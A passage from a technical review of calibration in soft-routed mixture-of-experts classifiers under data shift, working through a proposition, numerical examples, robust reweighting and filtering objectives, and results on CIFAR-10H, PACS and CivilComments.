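Fairness researchers use a similar condition called multicalibration. A predictor is multicalibrated for a set of weighting functions h if E[(Y − f(X)) h(X) | f(X)] = 0 for each of them. When h(X) = a(S), this condition requires the numerator in Proposition 4.1 to be zero. *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier result by Kim and others that a multicalibrated predictor stays calibrated under a shift in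 the inputs if the set of functions includes the density ratio, the factor by which each input becomes more or less common. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) extends the analysis using the distance between the true density ratio and the nearest available function. Proposition 4.1 applies the same principle to routing configurations and requires calibration to hold under all their reweightings.

Softmax weights vary continuously, so two different inputs will seldom have exactly the same configuration. If no two do, m(S) is the true probability for each individual input, and the condition m(S) = f(X) requires the mixture to get every one of those probabilities right, which no realistic model will do. The proposition is therefore more useful for describing how calibration fails, and by how much, than as a standard for a model to meet.

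### An example with two experts

Suppose two experts always say 0.5, so the mixture does too. There are three kinds of input.

| Input | Routing weights | True rate | Share in training | Share after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.7 | 25% | 10% |
| B | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.7 | 25% | 10% |
| C | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.3 | 50% | 80% |

In training, the overall event rate is 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.5, so the mixture is calibrated. Expert 1's total weight is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, of which 0.14 + 0.035 + 0.075 = 0.25 falls on events. Its weighted event rate is therefore 0.25/0.5 = 0.5, so it is also calibrated. By symmetry, so is expert 2.

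After the shift, the event rate is 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.38, but the model still predicts 0.5. Only the proportions of A, B and C have changed; the true rate, the routing weights and the experts' predictions are the same as before for every input. Proposition 4.1 gives the same error, −0.12, as the covariance between a and the event rates, where a is 1.6 for C and 0.4 for A and B.

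Wong and colleagues say that a shift of this kind breaks the mixture's calibration even though each expert remains calibrated on its own weighted view. In this example, the experts are calibrated in that sense only on the training data. After the shift, expert 1 still has a total weight of 0.5, of which 0.056 + 0.014 + 0.12 = 0.19 falls on events, so its weighted event rate is 0.38. Expert 2's rate is also 0.38, so both experts are as badly calibrated as the mixture.

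### The role of disagreement

The two experts in this example never disagree. Proposition 4.1 doesn't require disagreement either, because the error depends on the gap between m(S) and f(X), and experts that agree can all be wrong in the same direction. Wong and colleagues nevertheless attribute most of the fragility to inputs where several experts have substantial weight and make different predictions, since the output is then sensitive to small changes in the weights.

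Perfect calibration of both the experts and the mixture in fact rules out disagreement. Multiplying expert k's calibration condition by p and averaging over p gives E[r_k f_k Y] = E[r_k f_k²]. Adding up the experts gives E[f Y] = E[Σ_k r_k f_k²]. If the mixture is calibrated too, then E[f Y] = E[f²], and subtracting one equation from the other leaves

E[ Σ_k r_k(X) f_k(X)² − f(X)² ] = 0.

The expression in brackets is the variance of the experts' predictions under the routing weights. A variance can't be negative, so it must be zero on essentially every input. All experts with any weight on an input therefore give it the same probability. If calibrated experts disagree, the mixture is miscalibrated even before the data shift, as in the two-clue example.

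When the experts agree in this way, the mixture's error at each p is a sum of the experts' weighted errors. A shift that breaks the mixture's calibration must therefore also break at least one expert's calibration. The example is typical of the idealised setting in this respect.

Real experts and mixtures are only roughly calibrated, so the experts can disagree. Disagreement may still be a useful warning sign, and Wong and colleagues use it to choose which training examples get extra weight. The theory does not show that disagreement picks out the inputs that matter, so experiments have to test whether it does.

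### How different are hard and soft routing?

Hard routing protects calibration only against shifts that keep the event rate fixed within each pair of expert and predicted probability. Reweighting inputs inside an expert's region can change that rate. In a hard-routed version of the example, A goes to expert 1, B goes to expert 2, and C is split evenly between them. Each expert then handles equal amounts of input with event rates of 0.7 and 0.3, predicts 0.5, and is calibrated. After the same shift, each handles four times as much C as A or B, so the event rate in each region falls to 0.38 while the prediction stays at 0.5, the same error as with soft routing.

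Soft routing can also tolerate a change in how much the data favour each expert. Under hard routing, such a change mixes the experts' regions in new proportions, and the closest equivalent under soft routing does the same with their weighted views. If expert 1's view makes up 80% of the new data instead of 50%, then A grows to 34% of inputs, B shrinks to 16% and C stays at 50%, but the event rate is still 0.5. The mixture stays calibrated under such a shift whenever it and the experts are all exactly calibrated in training, because the new error at each p is a weighted sum of the experts' training errors, which are zero. Much of the contrast in the theory therefore comes from testing soft routing against a wider class of shifts than hard routing.

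This kind of failure can also happen without a router, as in the earlier example of two groups that share a confidence of 0.90. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, studied the loss caused by such hidden variation, called the grouping loss. Under the Brier score, it is the variance of the true probabilities among inputs with the same confidence, which is 0.04 in the two-expert example.

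Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimated a lower bound on this loss by dividing inputs with similar confidence into regions of the network's feature space and comparing the accuracy in each. They tested 15 standard image classifiers on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of familiar objects. Most had a substantial grouping loss, and recalibration did not remove it. They found little or none on the ordinary ImageNet validation set. A text classifier also showed grouping loss on topics absent from its fine-tuning data, but not on topics in that data. Single networks thus have the same weakness under shift, so measuring how much a router adds to it requires comparing the mixture with a similar network without one.

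Hard and soft routing still require different approaches to initial calibration. Under hard routing, calibrating each expert on its own region also calibrates the whole model, at least on data like the training data. With soft routing, this fails whenever experts that share an input disagree, so engineers need to check and correct the mixture's final output. Wong and colleagues also tested expert-by-expert calibration.

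### Mixture layers in language models

The theory covers mixtures that average probabilities at the output. It does not directly cover the mixture layers inside language models, whose experts make no predictions that could be calibrated. Later layers also transform the experts' combined output, so the final probability is not a weighted average of the experts' outputs.

The proof of Proposition 4.1 requires only that the configuration determines the output and that the shift depends only on the configuration. One could therefore define S as all the routing weights and expert outputs in the network, along with anything else that determines the answer. The formula would still hold, but a configuration this detailed would identify almost every text uniquely. The result would then be that inputs with the same confidence can differ in accuracy and that a shift can change their proportions, which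 is true of any network, with or without experts.

Separate evidence indicates that routing affects calibration in language models. Li and Wicker (2026), in *Variational Routing*, found that small random changes to a token's internal representation can alter the choice of experts. To address this, they made the router's choice probabilistic and learned the amount of randomness from the data. In fine-tuned versions of three models, from the Granite, Qwen and DeepSeek families, this cut calibration error by up to 94% on data similar to the training data. Changing the router can therefore improve calibration, but they did not test whether a shift in routing configurations causes miscalibration.

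Comparisons between architectures have so far shown no sign that mixture layers worsen calibration. Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, tested 80 models on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. One of their measures used a second model to judge how much uncertainty the wording of an answer conveyed. On that measure, mixture models in the Qwen3 family seemed to do better than dense ones, though Tao and colleagues caution that the trend needs further validation. The comparison also involved no controlled shift between training and test data.

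Wong and colleagues expect the failure to persist in larger models, and perhaps to get worse, because more experts allow more configurations for a shift to reweight. However, the error in Proposition 4.1 depends on how strongly the shift correlates with the event rates, and adding configurations need not increase that correlation. Their experiments used only four experts, so the prediction remains untested.

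## How are hard examples reweighted and filtered in a soft-routed mixture?

Wong and colleagues turned the exponential tilt into two training objectives for soft-routed mixtures. Both use the loss as a stand-in because nobody can observe in advance which routing configurations a shift will make more common. They assume that losses tend to be high where the mixture is fragile. Robust MoE reweights every example in the batch, while Robust Filtered reweights only the examples on which the routing seems to matter.

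### Robust MoE

A training step starts from the probability that the whole mixture gives to the correct label y. The loss on example i is the cross-entropy of that probability,

L_i = −log Σ_k r_k(x_i) f_k(x_i)_y,

where f_k(x_i)_y is expert k's probability for the correct label. The program computes the tilt weights q_i from the losses in the batch, with η = 2, and minimises the tilt-weighted mean loss

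L̄_q = Σ_i q_i L_i.

The experts have no separate losses, so an example's weight scales its effect on the experts and the router together. In a plain gradient step, the router's score for expert k changes in proportion to the example's weight times (h_k − r_k), where r_k is the expert's routing weight and h_k is its share of the mixture's probability for the correct label. In the earlier example, three experts gave a comment toxicity probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2, with routing weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If the comment is toxic, their shares are 0.79, 0.18 and 0.03, so the step raises the first expert's score and lowers the other two.

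Wong and colleagues train on the average loss for the first 40% of the run before applying the tilt, because the largest losses at first mostly reflect the random starting values of the parameters. This warm-up lasts 20 of 50 epochs (passes through the training data) for images and 2 of 5 for text. When they varied its length on CIFAR-10H, 15 to 25 epochs gave the best combination of accuracy and calibration. With a shorter warm-up, the tilt amplified the noise in the early losses, and with a longer one, too few epochs remained for the tilt to have much effect.

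They measure the tilt's strength by the perplexity of the weights, exp(−Σ_i q_i log q_i), which equals the batch size when the weights are uniform and 1 when a single example has all the weight. With η = 2 and batches of 128 images, the perplexity was 93.2, or 73% of the batch size. In that sense, the tilt acts roughly like averaging the worst 73% of the losses, which is CVaR with Γ ≈ 1.4. Raising η to 4 lowered the perplexity only to 53% of the batch size.

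These percentages depend on the trained model as well as on η. Wong and colleagues measured each one on a model already trained with that value, and a stronger tilt also makes the trained model's losses more even. On the batch of four examples with losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 2.0, the same η = 2 gives a perplexity of 1.5, or 37% of the batch. The measure also leaves out part of the emphasis on hard examples, because the tilt weights are not the weights on the examples' gradients in the update.

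### Negative weights on easy examples

Because the tilt weights depend on the losses, Wong and colleagues differentiate through both and get

∇L̄_q = Σ_i q_i ∇L_i + η Cov_q(L, ∇L),

where Cov_q is the covariance under the tilt weights. They do not go on to work out what this implies for single examples, but it takes one line. The covariance equals Σ_i q_i (L_i − L̄_q) ∇L_i, so the gradient of example i enters the update with an effective weight of

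w_i = q_i [1 + η(L_i − L̄_q)].

The effective weights sum to one, but an example's weight is negative whenever its loss is more than 1/η below the tilted mean. On the four-example batch with η = 2, the tilted mean is 1.85, so every example with a loss below 1.35 gets a negative weight.

| Loss | Tilt weight q_i | Effective weight w_i |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.02 | −0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.02 | −0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | −0.08 |
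| 2.0 | 0.91 | +1.18 |

A gradient step therefore pushes the three easy examples towards higher loss, even though the model already gets them right, and moves the router away from the experts that do best on them. This happens because L̄_q is an average. Raising the third loss from 0.5 to 0.6 shifts some tilt weight away from the hardest example, and the average falls from 1.849 to 1.841.

The plain entropic risk does not have this effect because its gradient, Σ_i q_i ∇L_i, has only positive weights. The same change in the third loss raises the risk slightly. A program could switch from one objective to the other by treating the tilt weights as constants when it computes the gradient.

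The same two formulas appear in reinforcement learning, where a program learns to act from rewards. In *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning*, Asadi and Littman (2016) compared two ways to summarise a list of estimated values by a number between their mean and their maximum. One, the tilt-weighted mean, has the same formula as the Robust MoE loss, and the other, mellowmax, is the entropic risk. They showed that mellowmax never decreases when one of its inputs rises and never changes by more than the largest change among its inputs. The tilt-weighted mean lacks the second property, and in a decision problem with two states it made a standard learning algorithm jump back and forth between two solutions. This shows that the choice between the formulas can matter in practice, but the instability need not carry over to training a classifier, which does not repeatedly update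 estimated values in this way.

The main consequence for a classifier is lower confidence. Both objectives reduce it, but Robust MoE reduces it further and can do so even on inputs whose labels are certain. Suppose half of the inputs have labels that are certain and the other half are coin flips. The entropic risk is smallest when the model gives probability 1 to the certain labels and 0.5 to each side of a coin flip. With η = 2, the Robust MoE loss is smallest when the model gives the certain labels a probability of only about 0.95. In the earlier example of an event that happens 70% of the time, the best prediction is about 0.54 under the Robust MoE loss and 0.57 under the entropic risk.

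There is a limit to how negative a weight can get. The effective weight is exp(KL) · exp(t)(1 + t)/n, where t = η(L_i − L̄_q) and KL is the relative entropy of the tilt weights from uniform ones. This is smallest at t = −2, so no weight can fall below −exp(KL − 2)/n. A perplexity of 73% corresponds to a relative entropy of 0.32, so the limit is about −0.19/n. In a typical batch for the finished CIFAR-10H model, each negative weight is therefore less than a fifth the size of an example's weight in average-loss training. However, easy examples can make up most of a batch, so their negative weights can add up, and the losses may have been more uneven when the warm-up ended, which would allow larger negative weights.

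The trained models behave as this analysis predicts. On CIFAR-10H images with over 90% human agreement, Robust MoE had a mean confidence of 0.82 and an accuracy of 0.93, compared with 0.98 and 0.95 for the average-loss mixture. Wong and colleagues describe all methods as well calibrated on these images, but Robust MoE is clearly underconfident, by 11 points. Negative weights may not be the main cause, because the entropic risk also lowers confidence. Wong and colleagues don't report a run that held the tilt weights constant, which would separate the two explanations.

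### Robust Filtered

Some examples have high losses for reasons unrelated to routing. They may be ambiguous, mislabelled or hard for every expert. Robust Filtered is meant to spare these by tilting only a subset A of the batch, while the ordinary mean loss keeps every example in play:

(1/n) Σ_i L_i + Σ_{i ∈ A} q_{i,A} L_i.

The weights q_{i,A} are the tilt weights computed within A, again with η = 2, and they sum to one. An example enters A if it meets either of two conditions:

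- Its mixture loss exceeds the loss of its best expert by more than 10⁻⁶. The best expert is the one that gives the correct label the highest probability, and Wong and colleagues call the difference the mixture regret.
- The experts' disagreement, Σ_k r_k ‖f_k − f‖², exceeds 0.01. This is the average squared distance between the experts' probability vectors and the mixture's, weighted by the router.

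The toxic comment above meets both conditions. The mixture gives the correct label a probability of 0.68 and the best expert gives it 0.9, so the regret is log(0.9/0.68) = 0.28. The disagreement is 0.15. If two equally weighted experts had given the correct label probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the disagreement would be 0.005, but the regret of 0.06 would still put the comment in A.

Wong and colleagues added the mean loss because lowering η restores the training signal from easy examples but weakens the emphasis on fragile ones, and raising it does the reverse. With a separate mean term, they can tilt A strongly without neglecting the easy examples.

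The objective reweights examples much more strongly when A is small, because the tilt weights sum to one however many examples A contains. If ten examples in a batch of 128 are in A and have equal losses, each gets about 14 times its ordinary weight. If all 128 are in A with equal losses, each gets twice its ordinary weight, so their relative importance doesn't change.

### How selective is the filter?

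The entry rules suggest that A contains nearly the whole batch. Wong and colleagues do not discuss this, but it follows from how a soft mixture combines its experts. The mixture's probability for the correct label is a weighted average of the experts' probabilities, so it cannot exceed the best expert's. Because softmax routing weights are always positive, the two are equal only if all the experts give the correct label exactly the same probability. Otherwise the regret is above zero, and even tiny differences can exceed the threshold of 10⁻⁶. Two equally weighted experts with probabilities of 0.9900 and 0.9901, for example, give a regret about fifty times the threshold.

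The first rule excludes only a few kinds of example. It excludes those with a mixture loss below 10⁻⁶, because the regret cannot exceed that loss. It also excludes those on which the experts give the correct label almost the same probability, or on which the router gives nearly all its weight to the best expert. If the best expert gives the correct label a probability of 0.99 and the others give it 0.5, the others' combined weight must be below about two in a million for the example to be excluded.

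With only two classes, as in CivilComments, the second rule catches no examples that the first misses. A disagreement above 0.01 means that the experts' probabilities for the correct label have a variance above 0.005. Because these probabilities lie between 0 and 1, the largest must exceed their average by at least 0.005. The regret is therefore at least about 0.005, or 5,000 times the first threshold. With more classes, the second rule can catch examples on which the experts agree about the correct label but spread the remaining probability differently.

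Raising the first threshold would not make the filter work as intended, because the regret depends on the ratio of two probabilities. On a mislabelled example, two equally weighted experts might give the recorded label probabilities of 0.001 and 0.002. Both are close to zero and the difference is negligible, but the regret is log(0.002/0.0015) = 0.29. On a correctly labelled example with probabilities of 0.90 and 0.80, the regret is 0.06. A threshold of 0.1 would therefore keep the mislabelled example and drop the correctly labelled one.

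If A is nearly the whole batch, Robust Filtered amounts to Robust MoE plus the mean loss. On the four-example batch, adding 0.25 to each effective weight and rescaling gives about 0.10, 0.10, 0.09 and 0.72, so no weight is negative. The limit derived above guarantees this whenever the relative entropy of the tilt weights is below 2, which holds as long as their perplexity is above 14% of the batch size. The mean term thus offers a simpler explanation for any advantage of Robust Filtered over Robust MoE, because it weakens the tilt and removes the negative weights that push up the loss on easy examples.

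Wong and colleagues do not report how many examples enter A, and they ran no test that separates the effect of the filter from that of the added mean loss. Such a test would train one mixture on the mean loss plus a tilt over the full batch, and another with a random subset the size of A. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) includes a random-subset control for a different method, which trains several networks whose predictions together span a range of plausible probabilities and gives extra weight to the highest-loss examples in each batch. Choosing the examples by loss worked better than choosing them at random, even with 10% or 20% of the CIFAR-10 training labels deliberately corrupted.

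### Discarding suspected outliers

Other methods filter by the size of the loss and ignore routing. In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) first observed that worst-case training did badly on real data. On COMPAS, a data set for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, with 5,049 training examples, CVaR and chi-square training were less accurate than average-loss training, and their accuracy fluctuated from epoch to epoch. Both robust methods became accurate and stable after the researchers removed the 1,000 examples that an average-loss model fitted worst, in five rounds of 200. Flipping 20% of the labels in the cleaned data hurt the robust methods badly again but barely affected average-loss training.

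The experiment with flipped labels is the stronger evidence because the experimenters knew which labels were wrong. *Contextures* (2025) revisits the COMPAS experiment and objects that the removed high-loss examples may not have been outliers. Removing the hardest fifth of a data set would make many methods look more stable.

At each training step, DORO drops the fraction ε of the batch with the highest losses and applies CVaR or chi-square training to the rest. In the four-example batch, setting ε = 0.25 removes the example with a loss of 2.0, which had half the weight under ordinary CVaR. The CVaR over the worst half of the remaining three is 0.40, with two thirds of the weight on the loss of 0.5 and one third on the loss of 0.2.

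On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs that Zhai and colleagues used for recognising blond hair, this filter raised the worst-group accuracy of CVaR training from 66.4% to 72.2%. On CivilComments, the filter raised it from 63.9% to 68.0%. The gain for chi-square training on CelebA, from 67.8% to 68.3%, was well within the margin of error. For all these results, Zhai and colleagues used group labels in the validation data to choose the settings and the epoch. They found no satisfactory way to choose without them, so the method still needs some group labels even though its training step uses none.

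Like CVaR, DORO cannot distinguish labelling errors from neglected minorities. It assumes that errors have the highest losses and that minority examples have the next highest. If ε is at least as large as a group's share of the data, the filter can discard the whole group. On CelebA the smallest group makes up about 0.8% of the data, and Zhai and colleagues used ε = 1% in several experiments. As they increased ε, worst-group accuracy rose, peaked at ε = 0.5% and then fell, as one would expect if the filter removes errors first and useful examples later.

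Their theorem has the same limit. It bounds the worst group's loss by the larger of two terms, one of which is (3σ/α)√(ε/(1 − ε)), where α is the smallest group's share and σ² bounds the mean squared loss. But the bound on mean squared loss alone implies that no group's mean loss exceeds σ/√α, so the theorem adds information only when ε is below about α/9. For the smallest group in CelebA, that would be less than 0.1%.

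Smooth weighting schemes can overemphasize outliers, just as CVaR can. *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) therefore adds a DORO-style filter to a smooth robust criterion. The exponential tilt is also smooth, and neither of Wong and colleagues' objectives has a comparable safeguard.

More recent work has improved the guarantees, though mostly for simple models. Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, treat corruption of the training data and later shifts as separate problems. They argue that combining outlier removal with CVaR-like sets of reweightings can be counterproductive, because such sets amplify extreme examples. They instead model the later shift as an adversary that moves examples a limited average distance. Their algorithm estimates averages using a method that tolerates corruption,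 and its error grows only in proportion to √ε even if an opponent who has seen the data replaces a fraction ε of it. The proof covers only convex losses applied to a weighted sum of the inputs, which excludes neural networks and therefore every MoE discussed here. Cao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron*, prove guarantees for a non-convex problem with arbitrary label noise and known groups, but only for a single neuron.

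*Distributionally Robust Federated Learning with Outlier Resilience* (2025) takes a more practical approach for models that many devices train together without pooling their data. On census records, it reduces the influence of people with capital gains above $20,000 and reports better accuracy for racial minorities. But most people with gains that large had high incomes, and income was what the model had to predict. Their records were unusual but probably correct and easy to learn, so this filter does not target labelling errors either.

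### Subtracting the loss that cannot be removed

An example can have a high loss for different reasons, and a second model can help distinguish them. In *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable*, Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022) train a small model on held-out data and record its loss on every training example. They call this the irreducible loss because it estimates the loss that would remain after good training on other data. The reducible loss is the current model's loss minus the irreducible loss. At each step, the method draws 320 examples and trains only on the 32 with the highest reducible loss. It is meant to speed up training, but its selection rule is also directly relevant to deciding which hard examples deserve extra weight.

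Mindermann and colleagues randomly changed 10% of the labels in CIFAR-10 and compared selection rules. Selecting by loss alone picked far more corrupted examples than random selection did, and final accuracy was 28%, compared with 85% for random selection and 91% for reducible-loss selection. With the original labels, selecting by loss reached 90%, so selecting hard examples did little harm until some of them were mislabeled.

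These results fit poorly with the explanation in *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* for why loss-based weighting still worked despite label noise. According to that paper, mislabelled examples have erratic losses and so seldom stay among the hardest for long, while minority examples have consistently high losses. Mindermann and colleagues' evidence is more direct, because they counted the corrupted examples that each rule selected. The two findings may still be compatible, because training only on the hardest tenth of examples is much more drastic than giving hard examples some extra weight.

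The table gives invented figures for four examples, each with a current loss of 2.0. Robust MoE would weight them equally, and DORO would have no basis for treating them differently.

| Example | Held-out model's probability for the label | Irreducible loss | Reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled | 0.01 | 4.61 | −2.61 |
| Ambiguous | 0.40 | 0.92 | 1.08 |
| Learnable, from a common group | 0.90 | 0.11 | 1.89 |
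| Learnable, from a rare group | 0.15 | 1.90 | 0.10 |

Ranking by reducible loss correctly puts the learnable example from a common group first and the mislabelled example last. But it gives the learnable example from a rare group almost no priority, because the held-out data contain too few similar examples for the small model to learn from. Mindermann and colleagues observed this in a version of CIFAR-100 in which 80 of the 100 classes kept only 6% of their examples. Selection by loss favoured the rare classes, while selection by reducible loss picked them somewhat less often than random selection did. They warn that the method could neglect minority groups and suggest training the small model on unbiased held-out data. Building such a set may require group labels.

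Mindermann and colleagues class ambiguous examples with mislabelled ones as noise. Their method still worked well when they trained on 60,000 generated digits with more than one plausible reading, while selection by loss did worse. The two kinds of noise differ for calibration, because a model should learn nothing from a wrong label but needs ambiguous examples to learn that the answer is uncertain.

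The selection rule handles this better than the shared label suggests. Suppose an ambiguous picture is a cat 70% of the time and the held-out model gives exactly that probability. If the current model gives 0.9, a copy labelled "cat" has a reducible loss of −0.25 and a copy with another label has a reducible loss of 1.10, so the rule favours the copy not labelled "cat" and the model's confidence in "cat" falls. If the current model gives 0.5, the rule favours the copy labelled "cat" and confidence rises. At 0.7, both reducible losses are zero. The rule therefore moves the model towards the held-out model's probability, whereas a tilt moves it towards 50%. The trained model can be only as well calibrated as the small held-out model, and Mindermann and colleagues measured accuracy and speed but not calibration.

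The mixture regret in Robust Filtered has the same form as the reducible loss, with the best expert in place of the held-out model. The best expert is a much poorer reference because it has trained on the same labels, including the wrong ones. The program also picks it separately for each example after seeing the label, so its advantage may be luck. This is why the mislabelled example with expert probabilities of 0.001 and 0.002 had a high regret, even though a held-out model would have marked it as unlearnable. A filter based on reducible loss could exclude such errors from the tilt, but it would also tend to exclude rare groups unless the held-out data represented them well. Neither Wong and colleagues nor Mindermann and colleagues tried this combination.

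## Does the reweighting help on ambiguous, shifted and subgroup data?

Wong and colleagues tested Robust MoE and Robust Filtered on ambiguous images, unfamiliar visual styles and comments about demographic groups. Both objectives made the predicted probabilities more reliable on the difficult data in all three tests, often by a large margin. Neither meaningfully improved accuracy, which mostly fell on the images and stayed level on the comments. It is doubtful that the router contributed much to the unreliable probabilities or to their improvement. A network without a router had the same problem, and the study did not train one with the new objectives.

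### Models and baselines

All the mixtures have four experts. The figures below are averages over five training runs with different random seeds, and each ± is a standard error. ECE uses 15 bins.

The baselines include the average-loss mixture and the single network without a router. Wong and colleagues also tried two existing calibration methods. Mixture of calibrated experts (MoCaE) fits a separate temperature to each expert in the trained average-loss mixture, then combines the experts with the original routing weights. Frequency-aware gradient rectification (FGR) computes a second gradient from a differentiable version of ECE. When the two gradients conflict, FGR removes the part of the main gradient that would worsen calibration. It also distorts a few training images as JPEG compression would. FGR makes each epoch about 2.5 times slower, and it can be combined with the Robust MoE loss.

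### Ambiguous images

CIFAR-10H records the labels that about 50 people gave to each of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images. Wong and colleagues call an image hard if its most popular label got less than 70% of the votes, which is true of 327 images. Another 8,721 images have more than 90% agreement. In the table, "scaled" means that temperature scaling was applied to the model's final output.

| Method | Accuracy, all | Accuracy, hard | ECE, all | Scaled | ECE, hard | Scaled |
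|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 92.2% | 64.8% | 0.054 | 0.048 | 0.276 | 0.256 |
| Average-loss mixture | 92.0% | 63.7% | 0.055 | 0.049 | 0.281 | 0.262 |
| MoCaE | 92.0% | 63.7% | 0.049 | 0.042 | 0.262 | 0.241 |
| FGR | 91.9% | 64.3% | 0.051 | 0.045 | 0.262 | 0.243 |
| Robust MoE | 90.4% | 61.2% | 0.090 | 0.036 | 0.074 | 0.115 |
| Robust Filtered | 91.0% | 62.4% | 0.013 | 0.007 | 0.122 | 0.139 |
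| FGR with Robust MoE | 90.3% | 60.0% | 0.083 | 0.028 | 0.065 | 0.108 |

On the hard images, Robust MoE cut the ECE from 0.281 to 0.074 and Robust Filtered cut it to 0.122. Over all images, however, Robust MoE raised the ECE from 0.055 to 0.090, while Robust Filtered lowered it to 0.013. Robust Filtered is therefore the better compromise, although the added mean loss may explain this just as well as the filter.

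Accuracy over all images fell by 1.6 points with Robust MoE and by 1.0 point with Robust Filtered. In a test set of 10,000, a 1.6-point drop is about 160 more errors, equal to half the number of hard images. Accuracy on the hard images also fell, but that drop could be chance because the standard errors are between 1 and 2 points.

The confidence plots show that the change comes from Robust MoE's lower confidence. On hard images, the average-loss mixture had a mean confidence of 0.91 and an accuracy of 0.64, whereas Robust MoE had 0.63 and 0.61. But Robust MoE's confidence was lower on every kind of image. Over the whole test set, its mean confidence was 0.80 and its accuracy was 0.90. Most of that underconfidence comes from the easy images, which are the great majority.

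The ECE of 0.074 is close to what a perfectly calibrated model would score on this test set. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) note in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* that ECE is sensitive to small test sets. If a model's predictions on 327 images are spread evenly over ten bins, each bin holds about 33 images, and chance alone moves a bin's accuracy roughly 0.06 from its true rate. A perfectly calibrated model would therefore score about 0.06. The fall from 0.281 is far too large to be chance, but the difference between 0.074 and the combined method's 0.065 is too small to interpret. The standard errors do not include this noise, because all five runs use the same 327 images.

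### Why temperature scaling fixes one error and worsens another

Temperature scaling lowered Robust MoE's ECE over all images from 0.090 to 0.036 but raised it on the hard images from 0.074 to 0.115. Wong and colleagues fit one temperature on 5,000 held-out images, most of them presumably easy. Robust MoE is underconfident on easy images, so the best temperature is below 1, which makes every prediction more confident. This makes the model overconfident on the hard images, where its confidence already matched its accuracy.

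A rough calculation that treats each prediction as a choice between two classes gives an effect of the right size. Raising the confidence on easy images from 0.82 to their accuracy of 0.93 takes a temperature of about 0.59. The same temperature raises a confidence of 0.63 to 0.71, which is 0.10 above the accuracy on hard images.

Even after scaling, both robust methods have a much lower ECE on hard images than the average-loss mixture, whose ECE falls only to 0.262. Wong and colleagues conclude that the robust methods do more than rescale confidence. They may be right, but the comparison could be unfair to the baselines, because temperature scaling helped them suspiciously little. It lowered the average-loss mixture's ECE from 0.055 to 0.049 over all images, and from 0.071 to 0.065 over all comments in CivilComments. Temperature scaling normally works well in cases like these, where the validation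 data resemble the test data and the model is overconfident. In *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) used it to cut a text classifier's ECE from 0.14 to 0.03.

The fitting procedure could be the reason. Wong and colleagues fitted the temperature with 50 iterations of L-BFGS, an optimiser that estimates where the minimum is and moves towards it, at a learning rate of 0.01. If each iteration covers 1% of the remaining distance, 50 iterations cover only about 40% of the total. Fitting the temperature fully would then lower the baselines' confidence further, on both hard and easy images, without changing their accuracy. This is only a suspicion, because they do not report the fitted temperatures, but it would be easy to check.

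### Unfamiliar visual styles

For each held-out style in PACS, the table gives accuracy first and ECE second, without temperature scaling.

| Held-out style | Single network | Average-loss mixture | Robust MoE | Robust Filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo | 94.3%, 0.031 | 94.1%, 0.033 | 93.1%, 0.018 | 93.0%, 0.016 |
| Art painting | 78.0%, 0.128 | 76.7%, 0.141 | 69.2%, 0.088 | 73.2%, 0.075 |
| Cartoon | 73.0%, 0.166 | 73.2%, 0.171 | 72.3%, 0.108 | 71.8%, 0.135 |
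| Sketch | 63.7%, 0.217 | 66.7%, 0.183 | 66.6%, 0.033 | 67.0%, 0.065 |

Both objectives lowered the ECE on every style. The largest gain was on sketches, where Robust MoE cut it from 0.183 to 0.033 with almost the same accuracy. The worst result was on art paintings, where Robust MoE's accuracy fell from 76.7% ± 0.7 to 69.2% ± 2.3. Robust Filtered lost 3.5 points there and was also better calibrated. Robust MoE did cut the ECE on art paintings from 0.141 to 0.088, but whether that is worth losing 7.5 points of accuracy depends on the use. A proper loss such as the Brier score would combine the two in one number, but Wong and colleagues report only accuracy and ECE.

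The theory doesn't explain these gains, because neither Proposition 4.1 nor the bound on the test loss covers domain shifts such as a new visual style. The gains may simply come from lower confidence. The baselines were overconfident on paintings, cartoons and sketches, so any loss that lowers confidence would have reduced their calibration error.

Temperature scaling is also less dependable here, because the temperature is fitted on the three training styles. On sketches, it raised the ECE of the single network from 0.217 to 0.230 and that of Robust MoE from 0.033 to 0.072. The robust objectives therefore have a practical advantage when an engineer has no data from the new domain, provided that the model is overconfident there.

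### Comments about identity groups

CivilComments gives the clearest result. Wong and colleagues trained on 45,000 comments and tested on 133,782, of which 55,346 mention at least one of eight identity groups. Toxicity classifiers often flag harmless comments that mention these groups.

| Method | Accuracy, all | Accuracy, identity | ECE, all | ECE, identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 91.3% | 86.7% | 0.069 | 0.105 |
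| Average-loss mixture | 91.2% | 86.6% | 0.071 | 0.108 |
| MoCaE | 91.2% | 86.6% | 0.066 | 0.101 |
| FGR | 90.6% | 85.7% | 0.044 | 0.065 |
| Robust MoE | 91.4% | 86.8% | 0.025 | 0.037 |
| Robust Filtered | 91.5% | 86.9% | 0.027 | 0.040 |

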